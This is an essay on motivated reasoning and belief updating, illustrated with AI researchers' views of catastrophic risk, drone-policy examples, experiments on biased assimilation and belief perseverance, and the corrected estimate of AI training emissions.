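In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio describes changing his mind about his life's work. He had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of AI before it came out and understood its argument, but he says he went on feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". He thinks most researchers want to believe their work is good for society. It hurts to think that they may have helped build something destructive, so they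 push the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments.

Bengio says he first looked for ChatGPT's failures when OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. Within a month or two he was impressed. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but came to expect it within 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. TIME reported that it took him all winter and much of the spring to begin to adjust, intellectually and emotionally.

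This is one man's recollection of a view he has since rejected, and it contains a second explanation for the delay. The systems in Bengio's laboratory were so far below human ability that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. That was a fair reason to think the danger was remote, and ChatGPT was new evidence against that view. We cannot tell from his account how much of the delay came from his attachment to his career and how much from the evidence he had. He thinks biases probably still affect him, and he mentions a 20-month-old grandchild who is often in his thoughts. Love for a child might help someone face a real danger, but it might also lead them to overestimate one.

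People who already worry about AI also have motives for preferring certain conclusions. Seth Herd, who shares that worry and moved from brain research to AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has written about these motives. In a comment on the forum post *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, he argues that the brain selects thoughts much as it selects actions, by how rewarding it expects them to be. Experience corrects a bad expectation only when something proves it wrong, which rarely happens with questions like how hard alignment will be. He thinks people who pride themselves on clear thinking get some protection if they enjoy discovering their mistakes, but they are not immune, because they can also enjoy thinking that they are right and others are wrong.

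Herd has also suggested that loyalty to a theory or a group could bias people in his field, as could seeing themselves as farsighted or brave enough to contemplate doom. He reports that he put off writing about motivated reasoning for a while because he feared doing it badly. His account mixes introspection with a theory of the brain, and he does not claim to know which way the bias pushes overall. Both he and Bengio now take the danger seriously, so neither can speak for researchers who still think it remote and who might give quite different reasons for their view.

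Critics of AI have incentives too, according to a 2026 essay by Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, professors and students at Boston University's Mind and Morality Lab. They think AI executives have come to believe their own hype, which earns the executives money if others believe it too. But they say AI threatens the income of writers, artists and academics, and could devalue the knowledge that gives them status. Opposing AI can show their peers that they are morally serious, while defending it invites their peers' anger. The essay repeats psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber.

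Kumar and colleagues did not measure anyone's reasoning, but they point out that intellectuals and artists used to celebrate remixing and oppose strict copyright and now accuse AI companies of theft, which seems inconsistent. This is at most suggestive, because a person could consistently tolerate copying by fans and object to copying by a company worth billions. The group also admits to its own stake, since some members have had to redesign their courses and others worry that people will assume they used AI for their essays.

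### Whether every motive concerns the self

Bengio writes about his self-image, while the taxi drivers in Bloom's remark are worried about their fares. Psychologists disagree about whether these are different kinds of motive. Kunda thought that any preference about the outcome could bias reasoning, including a wish to earn money, save effort or carry on with something enjoyable. Hutmacher and colleagues contrast this with Carpenter's 2019 argument that such wishes matter only as far as they involve the self-concept, a person's idea of who she is. In their example, a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is bad for her may resist the news because she wants to go on enjoying coffee, or because being a coffee drinker is part of who she is.

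The two views lead to different predictions about technology policy. Suppose the adviser inherits shares in a drone company, tells nobody and still thinks of herself as a critic of drones. If money is enough to bias her, she should become less critical of favourable safety studies. On Carpenter's view, the shares should matter little until she starts to see herself as an investor. If Carpenter is right, rules requiring officials to declare their financial interests would miss much of the problem, because a retired engineer who owns no shares could find bad news about drones harder to accept than a shareholder who can sell tomorrow.

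*Why Motivated Reasoning?* gives an everyday example of motivated reasoning without an audience. The author is playing a computer game at ten at night and should go to bed, but thinks that this turn is a bad place to stop and that losing half an hour's sleep will do no harm. The post uses the example to argue against the theory that motivated reasoning exists because it helped people negotiate with each other. The example is weaker evidence against Carpenter, because someone who is alone may still want to feel sensible.

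Hutmacher and colleagues cite experiments in which participants showed similar biases even in abstract learning tasks that had no bearing on their identities. The researchers who ran those experiments leave open whether the same mechanism is at work when people reason about politics or their careers.

Hutmacher and colleagues think relevance to the self-concept is the obvious guide to how biased someone is likely to be, but that nobody has shown it to be involved in every case. Carpenter's claim is also hard to test because almost any lasting pleasure can become part of a person's identity, so a defender could find the self-concept in nearly any example.

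Researchers also disagree about which part of a person's identity to measure. Some distinguish surface attitudes, such as opposing a particular law, from attitude roots, the broader worldviews and identities that underlie them. Roots could explain why nanotechnology divided people who had barely heard of it. But Hutmacher and colleagues point out that roots can be poor guides to individuals, since some conservatives strongly support climate policies. The connections between roots and attitudes also vary by country. Gun control, for example, divides Americans by party far more than it does people in many other places. The adviser's ten years building the licensing scheme might therefore be a better predictor of how she will read a crash study than her egalitarian worldview.

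### Why a motive does not refute a belief

Kumar and colleagues state that attributing motives to AI's critics does not refute the critics' arguments. Treating it as a refutation would be the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of its source. The number of people injured by drones, for example, does not depend on who would be pleased by it.

A person can have a motive for a belief that the motive did not produce. For example, an engineer at a drone company might say that drones are safe, and lose her job if the public decided otherwise. She may have joined the company because she had already studied the crash data and found it convincing. Companies and campaigns attract people who agree with them, so jobs and opinions would tend to match even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Even if she wanted drones to be safe from the start, the data may have been strong enough to convince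 someone without that wish. We could tell whether the motive made the difference only if we knew what she would have concluded without it. Experimenters can estimate this by giving a motive to some participants and not to others, but there is no such comparison for one engineer's career.

A motive affects how much weight a person's word deserves. Suppose a minister is 50% confident that a new drone is safe. An independent inspector would approve a safe drone 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, so his approval should raise the minister's confidence to about 82%. The company's engineer would also approve a safe drone 90% of the time, but she would approve an unsafe one 80% of the time, so her approval should raise it only to about 53%.

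The company engineer's praise for the drone is nearly worthless as evidence, but it is not evidence that the drone is dangerous, so the minister would be wrong to become more worried because of it. He could also ask for her test data and have someone else check it, so that he doesn't have to rely on her word.

People with a stake in a technology often know the most about it. Kumar and colleagues accept that academics and artists are experts on the institutions that AI may be damaging, even though they have reasons to dislike it. A minister who refused to hear from anyone with a stake in drones would ignore both the engineers who build them and the people who live under their flight paths.

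## Telling bias from reasonable resistance to new evidence

To say that someone moved too little in response to evidence, we need some idea of how far she should have moved. Bayes' rule provides one, and it is easiest to use with odds instead of percentages. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a credence of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

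new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

### How far one study should move people

Suppose an analyst at the transport ministry is 80% sure that a drone licensing rule prevents accidents, and then a study finds no effect. She thinks a study of this quality would find no effect 20% of the time if the rule worked and 80% of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/4, which lowers her odds that the rule works from 4:1 to 1:1 and her credence to 50%.

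She might instead think the study is weak, because it covered one summer and only a few hundred flights. A study that small would often find nothing even if the rule worked. If she puts the chance of this result at 72% with a working rule and 90% with an ineffective one, the ratio is 0.8 and her confidence falls only to about 76%. The table also shows a sceptical colleague who begins at 20% and takes the study at face value.

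| | Credence before | Likelihood ratio | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, study at face value | 80% | 1/4 | 50% |
| Analyst, study judged weak | 80% | 0.8 | 76% |
| Sceptic, study at face value | 20% | 1/4 | 6% |

Everyone in the table lowers their estimate. If the analyst and the sceptic both use 1/4, the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 44. If she uses 0.8 and he uses 1/4, it grows to 70, even though both moved in the right direction. So a growing gap doesn't show that anyone ignored the evidence. Whether 76% is a reasonable estimate for her depends on whether the study was as weak as she assumed, which they can investigate by checking how many flights it covered.

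The analyst and the sceptic would move in opposite directions only if one had a ratio above 1 and the other a ratio below 1, so they would have to read the result differently. That can also be reasonable. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, point out that Bayes' rule does not require people to agree about what is credible. In an example they borrow from other political scientists, a listener does the reverse of what a speaker advises because the listener thinks the speaker is well informed but has opposite interests.

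Suppose the analyst knows that a drone company paid for the study and hoped to show that licensing made flights more dangerous. She may reason that "no effect" was the most damaging result the company could find against the rule. If she thinks that result was 60% likely if the rule works and 40% likely if it does not, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and her confidence that the rule works rises from 80% to about 86%. The sceptic, who does not know who paid, falls to 6% after reading the same page.

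### Distrusting a surprising source

Many experiments on motivated reasoning describe the same study as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, or attribute the same information to a friendly or an unfriendly source. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) objects that these designs change more than people's motives. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) explains the main problem. A result that offends someone's politics usually also conflicts with their existing beliefs about the issue, and people judge information that conflicts with their beliefs differently even when politics isn't involved. The 1979 experiment on capital punishment has this problem, since the students who disliked a result also had reason to find it surprising.

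A strong belief can be a good reason to distrust a source that contradicts it. For example, a thermometer that reads 40°C in a snowstorm is probably broken.

The same reasoning applies to a research team. Suppose the analyst and the sceptic know nothing about the team behind the licensing study, and both think it is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful team gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a careless one gets it half the time. The analyst, who is 80% sure that the rule works, would expect a careful team to report "no effect" 26% of the time and a careless one to report it 50% of the time. When the team reports "no effect", her confidence that it is careful should fall from 50% to about 34%. The sceptic would have expected a careful team to report "no effect" 74% of the time, so his confidence should rise from 50% to about 60%. They now disagree about the team's competence,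 as people do in experiments on biased assimilation, and this disagreement can arise without either of them wanting a particular answer.

The analyst should still give the report some weight. Before it arrived, she thought a team of unknown quality would report "no effect" 30% of the time if the rule worked and 70% of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3/7 for both her and the sceptic, because it does not depend on how sure either of them is about the rule. Her confidence that the rule works should fall from 80% to about 63%.

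She thinks less of the team only because she believes in the rule. If she recalculated the likelihood ratio on the view that the team is probably careless, she would count that belief twice, once in her old odds and again in the ratio. Using 34% in place of 50% would give a ratio of about 0.57, and she would stop at 70%. She may use her lower opinion of the team when it reports on an unrelated subject. If she had separate grounds for thinking it careless, such as two withdrawn papers, she could have used a weaker ratio from the start.

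Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, offers a test for this kind of double counting in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). He assumes that the order in which people receive evidence should not affect what it is reasonable for them to believe. Suppose someone starts at 50% and reads two equally good studies of the rule, one with a ratio of 4 and the other with a ratio of 1/4. She should finish at 50%. If she reads the favourable study first and discounts whatever conflicts with her current view, she rises to 80%, gives the unfavourable study a ratio of only 0.8 and finishes at 76%. If she reads them in the opposite order, she finishes at 24%.

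Kelly uses this argument against Lord, Ross and Lepper, who thought their students could reasonably give more credit to studies that agreed with a well-founded belief. Both sides seem partly right, because the students could reasonably think less of a study whose result surprised them, but couldn't then use that low opinion to protect the belief that made the result surprising.

### When extra scrutiny is fair

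Kelly thinks that examining unwelcome evidence more closely is easier to defend than dismissing it. He imagines Cebes, who does not believe in immortal souls, listening to Socrates argue for them. Cebes might dogmatically say that the argument must contain a mistake because its conclusion is false. Or his suspicion might make him look harder, until he finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses. His reason for rejecting the argument is then the mistake itself, which would be just as good a reason if a believer in immortal souls had found it.

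Dogmatism can seem logical. If the rule really does prevent accidents, any evidence that it doesn't is misleading, and it seems sensible to ignore misleading evidence. Kelly credits the philosopher Gilbert Harman with solving this puzzle. The analyst may be justified today in thinking that any future evidence against the rule would be misleading. But once she has such evidence, she may no longer be justified in believing in the rule, and then she has no grounds for calling the evidence misleading.

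Kelly also argues that how strongly data support a hypothesis depends partly on which alternative explanations a person knows about. An analyst disappointed by the "no effect" result may notice that the licence obliged companies to report minor crashes for the first time, which would hide a real fall in accidents. If that explanation is plausible, the result counts for less against the rule. A colleague pleased with the result has no particular reason to look for another explanation, so the two could reasonably end up with different views of the same figures. Kelly adds that scientists also spend more effort on results their theories can't explain than on those the theories can explain.

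This defence weakens once people learn about their own habits. Kelly compares their situation to hearing about a man called Leopold only from someone who passes on the bad news and holds back the good. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you learn about the filtering, but it is unreasonable to leave your opinion unchanged after that. The adviser who checked only the ten favourable drone studies, and threw out four of them, is in a similar position. If she realises what she did, she should expect about four of the ten unfavourable studies to be flawed too, and treat the evidence as roughly even until she has checked them.

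Kelly considered it well established that mixed evidence drives people further apart. Later experiments have made this doubtful, but his argument about scrutiny does not depend on it.

### Why bias and fair updating look alike

Suppose one official is 80% sure that the rule works because she has read ten good studies, and another is 80% sure because he designed it. A new study with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 should bring both down to 50%. If it does, their responses won't show that his initial confidence was unjustified. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, describe this as a central difficulty for the field. Drawing on earlier theoretical work by Little, they say that a bias affecting only the starting belief is nearly impossible to detect with any experimental design. They also think such a bias does less damage in the long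 run, because people who read new evidence in the same way will eventually converge if they get enough of it.

Researchers can't easily observe the likelihood ratio either. Druckman and McGrath discuss an experiment in which Americans read that scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Democrats became more convinced, and so did Republicans who knew little about the subject, but knowledgeable Republicans did not change their views. They may have rejected the message because they disliked it, or they may already have had little trust in climate scientists. Druckman and McGrath conclude that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change fits both explanations. They add that motivated reasoning could still be common, even though it is hard to identify.

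The difference matters to anyone trying to persuade these people, because someone who distrusts the source may respond to the same facts from one he trusts, while someone who dislikes the conclusion may need a reason to mind it less.

People can also err when they update without favouring either side. Druckman and McGrath cite studies in which people, whatever their politics, believed more strongly in climate change on unusually warm days, even though one warm day is very poor evidence about the climate.

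### Experiments designed to separate them

One solution is to give people evidence of known strength. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues asked 501 Americans how likely it was that each of sixteen political statements was true. Half the statements favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two times in three. The likelihood ratio for TRUE is therefore 2, so someone who thought a statement was 50% likely to be true should move to 67% after seeing TRUE. Participants later rated all the statements again, and the researchers compared their answers with what Bayes' rule required.

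In this study and a second one, participants who did well on a test of analytic thinking finished closer to the Bayesian answer. They showed little sign of being more politically biased than the others, which is further evidence against the idea that clever people are better at fooling themselves.

Tappin and colleagues chose to measure beliefs rather than opinions of the evidence, because the two can differ. In Kunda's caffeine experiment, the heavy coffee drinkers who doubted the article still moved their beliefs about their own risk of disease substantially toward its claims.

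For *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler went further and gave people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. About 1,000 Americans first answered numerical questions. For one question, they were given the number of murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, which was 54, and asked for the figure in 2016, at the end of his presidency. Participants gave their median guess, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above or below their guess. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants had to estimate how likely it was that the message came from True News, and better estimates gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus.

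Someone whose median guess is 50 thinks there is a 50% chance that the true figure is higher, so she should expect True News to say "higher" half the time. Fake News says "higher" whenever the figure is lower, which she also expects half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the message should not change her view of the source. If it does, a strong prior can't explain the change, because her guess already reflects her prior.

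On nine political topics, participants nevertheless thought a message was about 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it suited their party than if it suited the other one. The difference was clear on eight of the nine topics taken separately, and it was larger among people with a stronger preference for one party. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, participants' trust in the messages fell between the two. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the results.

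Participants also trusted false messages about 6 points more than true ones on political topics, but not on neutral ones. Following a false message would always move a person's guess further from the truth. If someone's guess about crime was too high because she wanted it to be high, a false message would say that the real figure was even higher, which she would want to believe. Thaler takes this as a sign that earlier motivated reasoning had helped produce the wrong guesses.

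The main weakness of this design is that it depends on participants giving their real median. Someone who answered hastily might have thought harder on the next page and realised she had believed a higher figure all along. Thaler found that people spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, 14.6 and 14.8 seconds on average, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't quite rule it out. The results were also similar among participants whose guess lay exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds, so lopsided beliefs don't seem to explain them.

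Thaler's messages contained no arguments or data, but evidence about a new technology almost always does. Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information, so they relied on the principle that the order in which people receive information should not affect their conclusions. They showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans six real ballot measures. Each measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the lists of supporters could truthfully name politicians from either one. Some participants saw the list before reading a reason for or against the measure, and others saw it afterwards. If party loyalty affected how people read the reason, the list should have had more influence when it came first. It did not, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect.

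This is in tension with Thaler's result. The two may differ because people had little at stake in measures that both parties supported, while Thaler had picked topics on which the parties were bitterly divided.

Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a clean test has to create the motive, because existing party loyalties come with years of different beliefs. Little and Nunnari did this in a second experiment by telling people to argue for or against a ballot measure. When participants learned their side after reading the information, those who had to argue for the measure were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who had to argue against it. The difference was nearly 12% when they learned their side before reading. The information was the same, so knowing which side they had to defend seems to have affected how they took it in. Little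 and Nunnari suggest that arguing may bias people more than belonging to a party does, and that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to this bias than voters.

Another way to create a motive is to pay people more if one answer is true. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, did this in a laboratory game. A computer drew a coloured ball from one of two urns, and participants estimated how likely it was that the ball came from a particular urn. The mix of colours depended on which of two carts the urns were on, which participants didn't know, so the ball's colour had two possible explanations. Paying participants more if the ball came from that urn raised their estimates by only 1.7 percentage points overall. The increase was about 0.5 points among the majority who took both explanations into account, and 8.4 points among the roughly 17% who settled on whichever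 explanation fitted best.

The analyst faces a similar choice if a "no effect" result could mean that the rule failed or that companies started reporting more crashes. Qiao's results suggest that the analyst's hopes would do less harm if she kept both explanations in mind instead of picking one.

### What people say they would do

Researchers can also ask people in advance how far a fact would move them, and use the answer as the standard for judging how far it does. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, did this with 2,000 Americans and nine issues, including climate change, gun control and taxes on the richest 1%. Each participant guessed a relevant figure for each of five issues. Some then gave their opinion without learning the true figure, while others learned it first. The rest were shown a figure without knowing whether it was real, and said what their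 opinion would be if it were.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information* describes the question on crime. Participants knew that New York and Los Angeles, which had Democratic mayors, had 6.7 murders per 100,000 people, and guessed the rate in the two largest cities with Republican mayors. The actual rate was 13.5. They then said whether they thought the policies of Democratic mayors led to more crime.

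Across the nine issues, people who considered the true figure as a hypothetical predicted opinions clearly different from those of people who had not seen it. But people who actually learned the figure held much the same opinions as those who had not. Distrust of the source does not easily explain this, because the hypothetical question named the same source. Someone who thinks the FBI's figures are worthless should have said that the figure wouldn't change her mind.

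The gap came mostly from unwelcome facts. It was mainly Republicans who resisted the murder figures, and Democrats did the same with facts that were awkward for them. Five of the nine issues showed a clear gap when considered individually.

At the end of the survey, the people who had answered hypothetically learned that the figure was true and gave their real opinions. On the question they had already answered, they mostly kept to their hypothetical answer. Each issue also had a closely related question that they had not answered in advance. On crime, for example, one question was about Democratic mayors' policies and the other was about whether criminal justice should put rehabilitation before punishment. On the questions they had not answered in advance, the gap was almost as large as among people who had never answered hypothetically.

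A week later, much of the gap had returned even on the questions people had answered in advance, although it was still smaller than on the related questions. The effect therefore seems narrow and seems to depend on people remembering what they said. They may have been trying to look consistent with an answer they had given minutes earlier, rather than weighing the fact more fairly.

Lilley and Wheaton treat the gap between what people said and what they did as a measure of motivated reasoning. But people may simply be bad at predicting their own behavior. Someone who considers a fact in isolation may think it would matter a lot, then find that it is one consideration among twenty. The procedure could have encouraged this, because the hypothetical group saw three different values for each figure, on separate pages, and may have felt they should give three different answers.

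Lilley and Wheaton could reply that plain misprediction should affect welcome and unwelcome facts equally. That argument is good but not conclusive. They counted a fact as unwelcome to one side if it was closer to the other side's typical guess, so unwelcome facts were usually also more surprising. If people all move only a tenth as far as they expect to, the shortfall will be largest where they expected to move furthest, which will tend to be on surprising facts.

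People may also accept a fact and keep their opinion, as many did in the fact-checking experiments. A Republican could believe the murder figures and still blame Democratic mayors for crime, because four cities are a small sample and cities differ in other ways. That explanation is less convincing for Lilley and Wheaton's participants, because people like them had said the figure would change their opinion.

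Misprediction and motivated reasoning can also occur together, if people fail to predict their own bias. Half of Thaler's participants could say how much they would pay for a message before seeing it. They valued messages on political and neutral topics equally, which suggests that they did not expect politics to distort their judgement. People may be better at recognizing their bias on moral questions. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people are largely aware of such bias.

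Repeating the experiment with many facts that are surprising but suit neither side could show how much of the gap is misprediction. Lilley and Wheaton classed eight of their issues as favouring the left or the right, so the Olympics was the only neutral one.

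## Why beliefs survive when their first evidence is withdrawn

A belief can outlast its evidence even when nobody wants it to be true. Suppose the adviser began at 50%, read a crash study with a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and moved to 70%. The researchers then admit they made up the crashes. She has no stake in drones and has told nobody her view, so she should go back to 50%. In experiments since the 1970s, people whose evidence was withdrawn like this have usually moved only part of the way back.

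She should not always return to her starting point when a study is withdrawn. If she had also read an independent hospital report with a ratio of 3/2, it and the crash study together would have taken her to about 78%, and losing the crash study should leave her at 60%. To work that out, she would have to remember how much each report had moved her and check that the hospital had not relied on the invented crashes.

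### Suicide notes and firefighters

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them at random that they had done well or badly, and later admitted that these results had nothing to do with their answers. Participants understood and accepted this, but the false results still strongly affected how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future.

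Vanity cannot be the whole explanation, though people may cling to a flattering score. In the second experiment, observers who watched the test and overheard the researchers' admission also kept their first impressions of the participants. Participants generally gave up their false impressions of themselves only when the researchers also explained how such impressions can survive.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, chose a subject that mattered little to the participants. Sixty Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and saw whether each had chosen the risky or the cautious option in five dilemmas. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the rest. Each student wrote a page explaining the link, and two thirds of them then learned that the researchers had made the link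 up. For comparison, ten more students never learned which firefighters had succeeded.

The students then anonymously estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. Among those who still trusted the cases, students who had read about a successful risk-taker expected good firefighters to choose the risky option 42 percentage points more often than bad ones. Those who had read the opposite expected good firefighters to choose it 11 points less often. The gap between the two groups was therefore 53 points, and it was still 37 points among students who knew that the link was invented. The comparison group expected good firefighters to take the risk 19 points more often, so the invented cases had shifted estimates in both directions.

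The students could all describe the correction accurately, and none said they doubted it. But they still thought the link they had read about was the true one. Some worried, for the researchers' sake, that nobody in the other group would believe the opposite.

### How an explanation outlasts its evidence

Anderson and colleagues thought that the students had replaced the evidence with an explanation. A student who reads about a successful risk-taking firefighter looks for a cause, and may picture him running into a burning building while a timid colleague stands outside. One who reads about a successful cautious firefighter may picture him weighing the danger while a reckless colleague endangers everyone. Neither explanation depends on the firefighters having existed, so each seems just as convincing after the researchers admit to inventing them. The student also has no other explanation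 to compare hers with, because nothing has prompted her to explain the opposite result.

A second experiment tested this by asking only some of its 60 students to write an explanation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each group of ten expected good firefighters to choose the risky option.

| | Read about a successful risk-taker | Read about a successful cautious firefighter | Gap |
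|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the cases were invented, no explanation | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Wrote an explanation, then told | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Told, no explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

Writing an explanation nearly doubled the gap that survived the correction. But no group wrote one and was then left to trust the cases, so the writing may have strengthened the belief at the start instead of protecting it from the correction. Some belief also survived without a written explanation, perhaps because people explain things to themselves unprompted. In the first experiment, students who gave a general reason kept more of their belief than those who restated the two cases. In the second, this pattern was weaker and could be due to chance.

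Anderson and colleagues accept that keeping some of the belief can be reasonable. An invented case might draw a student's attention to a real cause she had overlooked, or remind her of a firefighter she once knew. But the researchers led students to opposite conclusions with equal ease, and the two groups cannot both have been right. A student who realised she would have found an equally good explanation for the opposite result should give her own explanation little weight.

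The effect has replicated with similar materials. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) reports an experiment in which 366 people, most in Britain, were given an invented study favouring risk-taking firefighters. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means no link, average opinion rose from 4.26 to 5.55. It fell only to 5.10 when participants learned that the study was made up, so the retraction undid about a third of the shift. By the paper's measure, 68.5% of participants still held a shifted opinion. That share may be somewhat inflated, because a change of just 0.2 points counted and the questions differed between measurements.

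People already have views on most real policies, and *Enhancing misinformation correction* (Siebert and Siebert, 2024) tested one such policy, remote work. An invented article said that companies did better when staff worked remotely. Among 876 people, average opinion rose from 4.08 to 4.82, then fell to 4.62 after the retraction. The article changed opinions less than the firefighter study had, but the retraction undid only about a quarter of the change. Each experiment took about 20 minutes, so neither can show how long the effect lasts.

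### A corrected estimate of AI's emissions

An early claim about a technology often becomes known through one memorable number. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated that training one language model could emit as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their lifetimes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this figure was for a model trained with neural architecture search, an automated procedure that tries out many designs and is not part of ordinary training.

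*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) re-estimated the search's emissions using details of its hardware and data centre, and cut the estimate 88-fold, which would reduce it from roughly 280 tonnes to about 3. According to *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), Strubell and colleagues had also lowered their estimates to allow for renewable energy.

*Misinformation by Omission* (2025) describes how people came to treat the "five cars" estimate of carbon emissions as typical of AI training. The original article also reported training jobs that emitted as little as 12 kilograms.

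A reader in 2019 could readily explain the number, since large models need many computers, and computers use electricity that often comes from burning fuel. That reasoning still held in 2021, so the belief could survive the correction, even though the reasoning does not establish whether the total is 3 tonnes or 280. Perseverance is only a plausible explanation here, because *Misinformation by Omission* documents how people used the number but does not measure what they believed after seeing the correction.

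For more recent models, *Misinformation by Omission* cites Google's report that training its Gemma models emitted about 1,248 tonnes, and Meta's figure of 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3. These are more than 4 and 40 times the five-car estimate, respectively, although each covers a whole family of models. Someone who ignored the 2021 correction and still believed that training a large language model pollutes more than five cars might now be right about some of them. She would still have been wrong to ignore the correction, because she did not have these figures at the time.

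### How much corrections achieve

Related research studies beliefs about single events instead of general theories. Participants read a news story that includes a false detail, read a correction, and then answer questions about what happened. They often keep using the false detail in their answers. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

One explanation is that people remember the original claim but fail to recall the correction when they need it. Another is that they build a mental picture of the event and never fully revise it, partly because removing the cause would leave the event unexplained. Anderson and colleagues gave a similar explanation to this second one for the firefighter results. The second explanation also fits the finding that corrections work better when they supply another cause, though even then the original claim often keeps some influence.

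Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, compared these explanations in an experiment with 435 people. Participants read that a waterworks had shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and later that there was no evidence against the company. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. The accusation had more lasting influence when the journalist made it, and less when the journalist corrected it, but only if participants knew who was speaking before they read the statement. Learning the source afterwards made no difference, even though participants knew it by the time they gave their final judgements. This suggests much of the effect arises when people take in the story and the correction, not when they try to recall them.

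Some continued influence may be reasonable. A lack of evidence against a company does not prove it innocent, and a reader may reasonably doubt a blogger who says the company is innocent. The firefighter experiments are stronger evidence of error because the people who made up the cases said that they had. The effect also varies with the subject. *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed evidence from three experiments on whether a retracted accusation still affects people's impression of a man called John.

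Corrections work, but usually only in part, according to the summary of the research in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*.

The content of a correction matters too. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed people a video of a theft and then misled them about details, such as whether the thief took a wallet or a camera. Some people still gave the false answer a week after an ordinary debriefing. In a second experiment, with 439 people, a debriefing that named the false details removed the effect of the misinformation.

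Siebert and Siebert also found that counter-arguments worked better than a retraction alone. In the firefighter experiment, people whose opinions were still shifted after the retraction returned roughly to their original views once they read three arguments for the opposite side. Opinions in a control group that read no arguments did not change. But those arguments were new reasons to favour caution, so they may have offset the false study's influence without removing it.

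### The backfire effect

For some years, many researchers feared that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that some people became more certain of their existing views after reading information that contradicted claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. This became known as the backfire effect, and it suggested that a government agency or newspaper might do harm by correcting a falsehood.

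Wood and Porter (2019) looked for the backfire effect on a wide range of political issues and found that people generally moved towards the facts. In Guess and Coppock's experiments on capital punishment, people also moved in the direction of the evidence they read. The older result still remained influential. In 2019, Stanley and colleagues called it "particularly powerful", while citing Wood and Porter as contrary evidence.

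Other researchers proposed that a correction might backfire by repeating a myth and so making it more familiar. A 2017 study seemed to find this with vaccine misinformation. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) failed to reproduce the result and found no backfire from familiarity or fear.

Some of the early findings may have come from the way researchers measured beliefs. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* summarises a 2020 review in which Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that most studies reporting backfire measured belief with a single question. A careless answer affects a single-question measure more than an average of several questions. Participants may also have guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly.

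In Stanley and colleagues' study, many participants who kept their position on issues such as fracking became more confident in it after reading reasons for both sides. These results do not establish backfire, because the reasons for their own side could have raised their confidence, and the group excludes anyone the opposing reasons persuaded to switch.

These studies give officials little reason to withhold a correction for fear of strengthening the false belief. Some corrections may still backfire, and an average can hide a few people whose false belief grows stronger.

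### Accepting a correction and keeping a policy

A person can fully accept a correction and still want the same policy. Hutmacher and colleagues report that giving people more information often has only a limited effect on their attitudes, arguably because it leaves their values and identities unchanged. They suggest that an appeal to protecting God's creation might persuade a conservative to support climate policy more easily than a critique of economic growth would. Some studies do find that information changes attitudes, especially when it conveys a clear scientific consensus.

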